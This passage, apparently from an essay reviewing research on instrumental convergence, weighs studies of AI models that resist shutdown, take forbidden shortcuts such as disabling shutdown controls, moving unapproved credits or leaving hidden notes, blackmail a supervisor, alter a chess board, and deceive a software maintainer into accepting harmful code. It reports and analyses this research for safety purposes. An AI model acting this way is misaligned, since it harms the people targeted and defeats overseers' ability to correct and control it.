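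These results count against survival as a final goal. A model that valued its own existence should have resisted most when it was about to be wiped, and finishing the maths should have made no difference. But the instrumental convergence thesis is that agents value survival as a means to their other goals, not for its own sake. An agent that wants to survive only to finish its maths has no reason to resist once the maths is done, and an agent whose most important instruction is to shut down doesn't need to survive to carry it out. So (b) also predicts the compliance in the last three rows.

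Readers of the DeepMind post argued about this. One held that the models do recognise shutdown as an obstacle to their goals but prioritise explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing avoiding shutdown because it would interrupt the current task from a general tendency towards self-preservation instilled by training. The researcher thought the first was enough to explain the results, and so no longer counted them as evidence of the second. The reader answered that training need not instil the general tendency separately, since applying the same reasoning to more and more tasks would produce it.

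The narrow version is a case of instrumental reasoning, and ambiguous instructions don't rule that out. A model may have put the maths first because its instructions were unclear, then resisted shutdown because staying on helped it finish. But convergence requires the same behaviour across many different goals, and these experiments used only one. The shutdown would also have directly stopped the model from finishing its task, so predicting the problem took very little foresight.

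Thorstad also doubts how far the results extend. Most of the 13 models were not hard to correct, and the main exception, Grok 4, already had a reputation for unusually high safety risks. No harm depended on whether the models shut down. A model that resists shutdown to finish some maths problems may still stop when its actions would hurt people, if it cares about people at all. A model can also prefer to continue but stop when asked, which Thorstad compares to a dog dropping something on command that it would rather eat.

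### Taking resources and access

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested a wider range of behaviour in seven office-like computer tasks. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to run out of budget. The agent can scale the service down and ask for more money, or move credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the agent has to save a machine-learning run before a cost-control system stops it, and the shortcut is to disable the shutdown controls. Other shortcuts include using an account with more privileges and leaving hidden notes for future sessions. The instructions never point out the shortcut, so the agent has to find it in the files and tools available to it.

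Ten models did every task under eight conditions, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while the other eight models averaged 2.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. (With 168 runs each, this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.)

The conditions differ from one another in one respect at a time, which makes this the most informative design so far for (b).

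| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, and the agent is being watched | 6 |
| The same, but the rule about the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| The same, and success is critical | 4 |
| The same, and the stakes are critical and existential | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
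| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

Of the results in these studies, the contrast between 17 and 1 comes closest to isolating the effect of usefulness. The models had the same permission in both conditions, so they weren't simply taking whatever they were allowed to take. The increase from 4 to 37 also suggests that usefulness mattered, because the shortcut had become the only way to finish the task.

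The recordings support this reading. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed all 86 cases and confirmed that the model took a shortcut aimed at the task in 83. In 78 of these, the model's own text linked the shortcut to the task, and in 74 the model had tried the official procedure first. In 69, it had opened the relevant policy or a document stating the limits before it acted, so unclear rules are unlikely to explain most of the shortcuts.

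The same table also contains evidence against a strong version of (b). With the official procedure blocked, the models did not use the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs, and usually failed the task as a result. When the budget task had no permitted solution, GPT-5.5 reported the remaining shortfall and stopped. Presumably a disposition to follow rules outweighed the usefulness of the means, as one would expect from Thorstad's objection about conflicting goals. Even when the shortcut was permitted and useful, the models did not use it in 193 of 210 runs. They had little to gain from it because the official procedure worked in that condition, but an agent inclined to acquire extra resources would probably have used it more often.

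GLM-5.1 broke the rule in the blocked budget task and moved only the 500 credits it was short. A single recording proves little, but this is how an agent behaves when it seeks a resource for a specific purpose. An agent that gathered resources in case they became useful might have taken more.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that shortcuts of this kind don't by themselves confirm the instrumental convergence thesis, because the benchmark records the models' behaviour without revealing their goals. There were also only seven tasks, and three of them produced 73 of the 86 cases. The two conditions with the biggest contrast aren't perfectly matched either, because each blocked task also had to include a workaround that worked.

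### A test that affected real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge and left their internet access on. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs of its model Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used deception to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

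According to AISI, the agent did this to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or specifically told it not to. Errors in some prompts led it to believe that no permitted solution existed, which resembles the blocked condition in the office tasks. In other runs, it went beyond the task's limits even though it had what it needed to succeed within them.

This is the most direct evidence here for link (d), that control-seeking extends to taking power from people. The maintainer had the right to decide what went into the project, and an agent with an unrelated goal tried to get around that decision. The agent sought influence over a person as a means to its goal, and no designer had built that influence into the reward. The case is narrower evidence for (b), because all the runs had the same goal of solving the challenge. The agent also tried to get other people to run harmful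 code, but AISI describes this as part of the same effort.

The model's beliefs are also uncertain. In October 2026, AISI published an investigation of how far alignment failures had contributed to the incident (AISI 2026). The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al. 2026), describes simulated replications of the test. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. If it sincerely believed this, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it treats real people. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

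Newer models don't follow one trend. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that later models behaved better, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of being tested. But in September 2026, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

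### Imitation and habits from training

Researchers can test the ambiguity explanation by giving clearer instructions, but two other explanations are harder to separate from (b). One is that models imitate their human-written training text, which includes many characters who fight to stay alive and many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. The other is that training on tasks has taught models to keep working until the task is done, whatever obstacles they meet.

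Imitation is most plausible as an explanation when an experiment resembles a story. Thorstad describes a test in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Blackmail was useful to the model, but it was also the obvious thing to happen next in a story with these details.

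Tests that score only what a model writes are even more exposed to this problem. In one such test, InstrumentalEval, a second model judges whether the answers contain reasoning about things like evading shutdown or self-copying. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which describes the test, warns that a high score doesn't establish that the tested model has a corresponding internal goal.

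Some behaviour is easier to explain as imitation than as useful to the agent's goal. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. Keeping another model running has no obvious benefit for an agent's own task, so (b) gives no clear reason to expect it. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned a protective instinct from human data, though they also mention a general aversion to harming other agents as a possible explanation.

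In the office tasks, more dramatic situations did not produce more resistance, as they should have if imitation were the main cause. The number of shortcuts stayed at 4 out of 210 when the stakes were raised to critical and was 3 when they were existential, whereas a blocked procedure, which is not dramatic, led to 37. Threatening to wipe and replace Gemini 2.5 Pro also had no effect, but Google DeepMind added that threat only after making the instructions clear, so it might have had an effect under the vaguer ones.

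The habit explanation fits the office tasks much better. A model that has learned to keep trying until it succeeds will look for a way round a block and ignore a shortcut that doesn't help. The explanation also fits the chess agents described in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper on how researchers study scheming in AI. When playing a strong program, these agents sometimes altered the board, especially when told that they couldn't win by normal play. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which only protected its off switch, they changed the position so that they could win.

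Habits should also vary with how each company trains its models, and they do. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model in an analysis of its cybersecurity tests had tried to cheat at least sometimes, and that more capable models showed no clear tendency to cheat more or less. It concluded that the details of training substantially shape this behaviour. The large gap between the two Gemini models and the other eight in the office tasks suggests the same. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts, although the most capable models should have taken the most if recognising that control is useful were enough to make a model seek it.

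A habit of this kind is partly compatible with instrumental convergence. Training may have instilled the habit because getting around obstacles helped with many different training tasks, much as evolution may have given people a love of status. That would support (a) for those tasks, but not (b).

Timing could help separate the two. In most of the confirmed shortcuts in the office tasks, the model tried the official procedure before taking the shortcut. An agent that understood the general value of control would sometimes act earlier. A researcher could give agents many unrelated tasks, each with a harmless and permitted chance at the start to obtain more storage, a longer session or a second account. In half the runs the agent would learn that something might go wrong later, and in the other half that nothing could. If agents only have a habit of pushing past obstacles, this information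 should make no difference at the start, since there is no obstacle yet. If (b) is right, agents should take the extra resources more often when they might need them, whatever their task.
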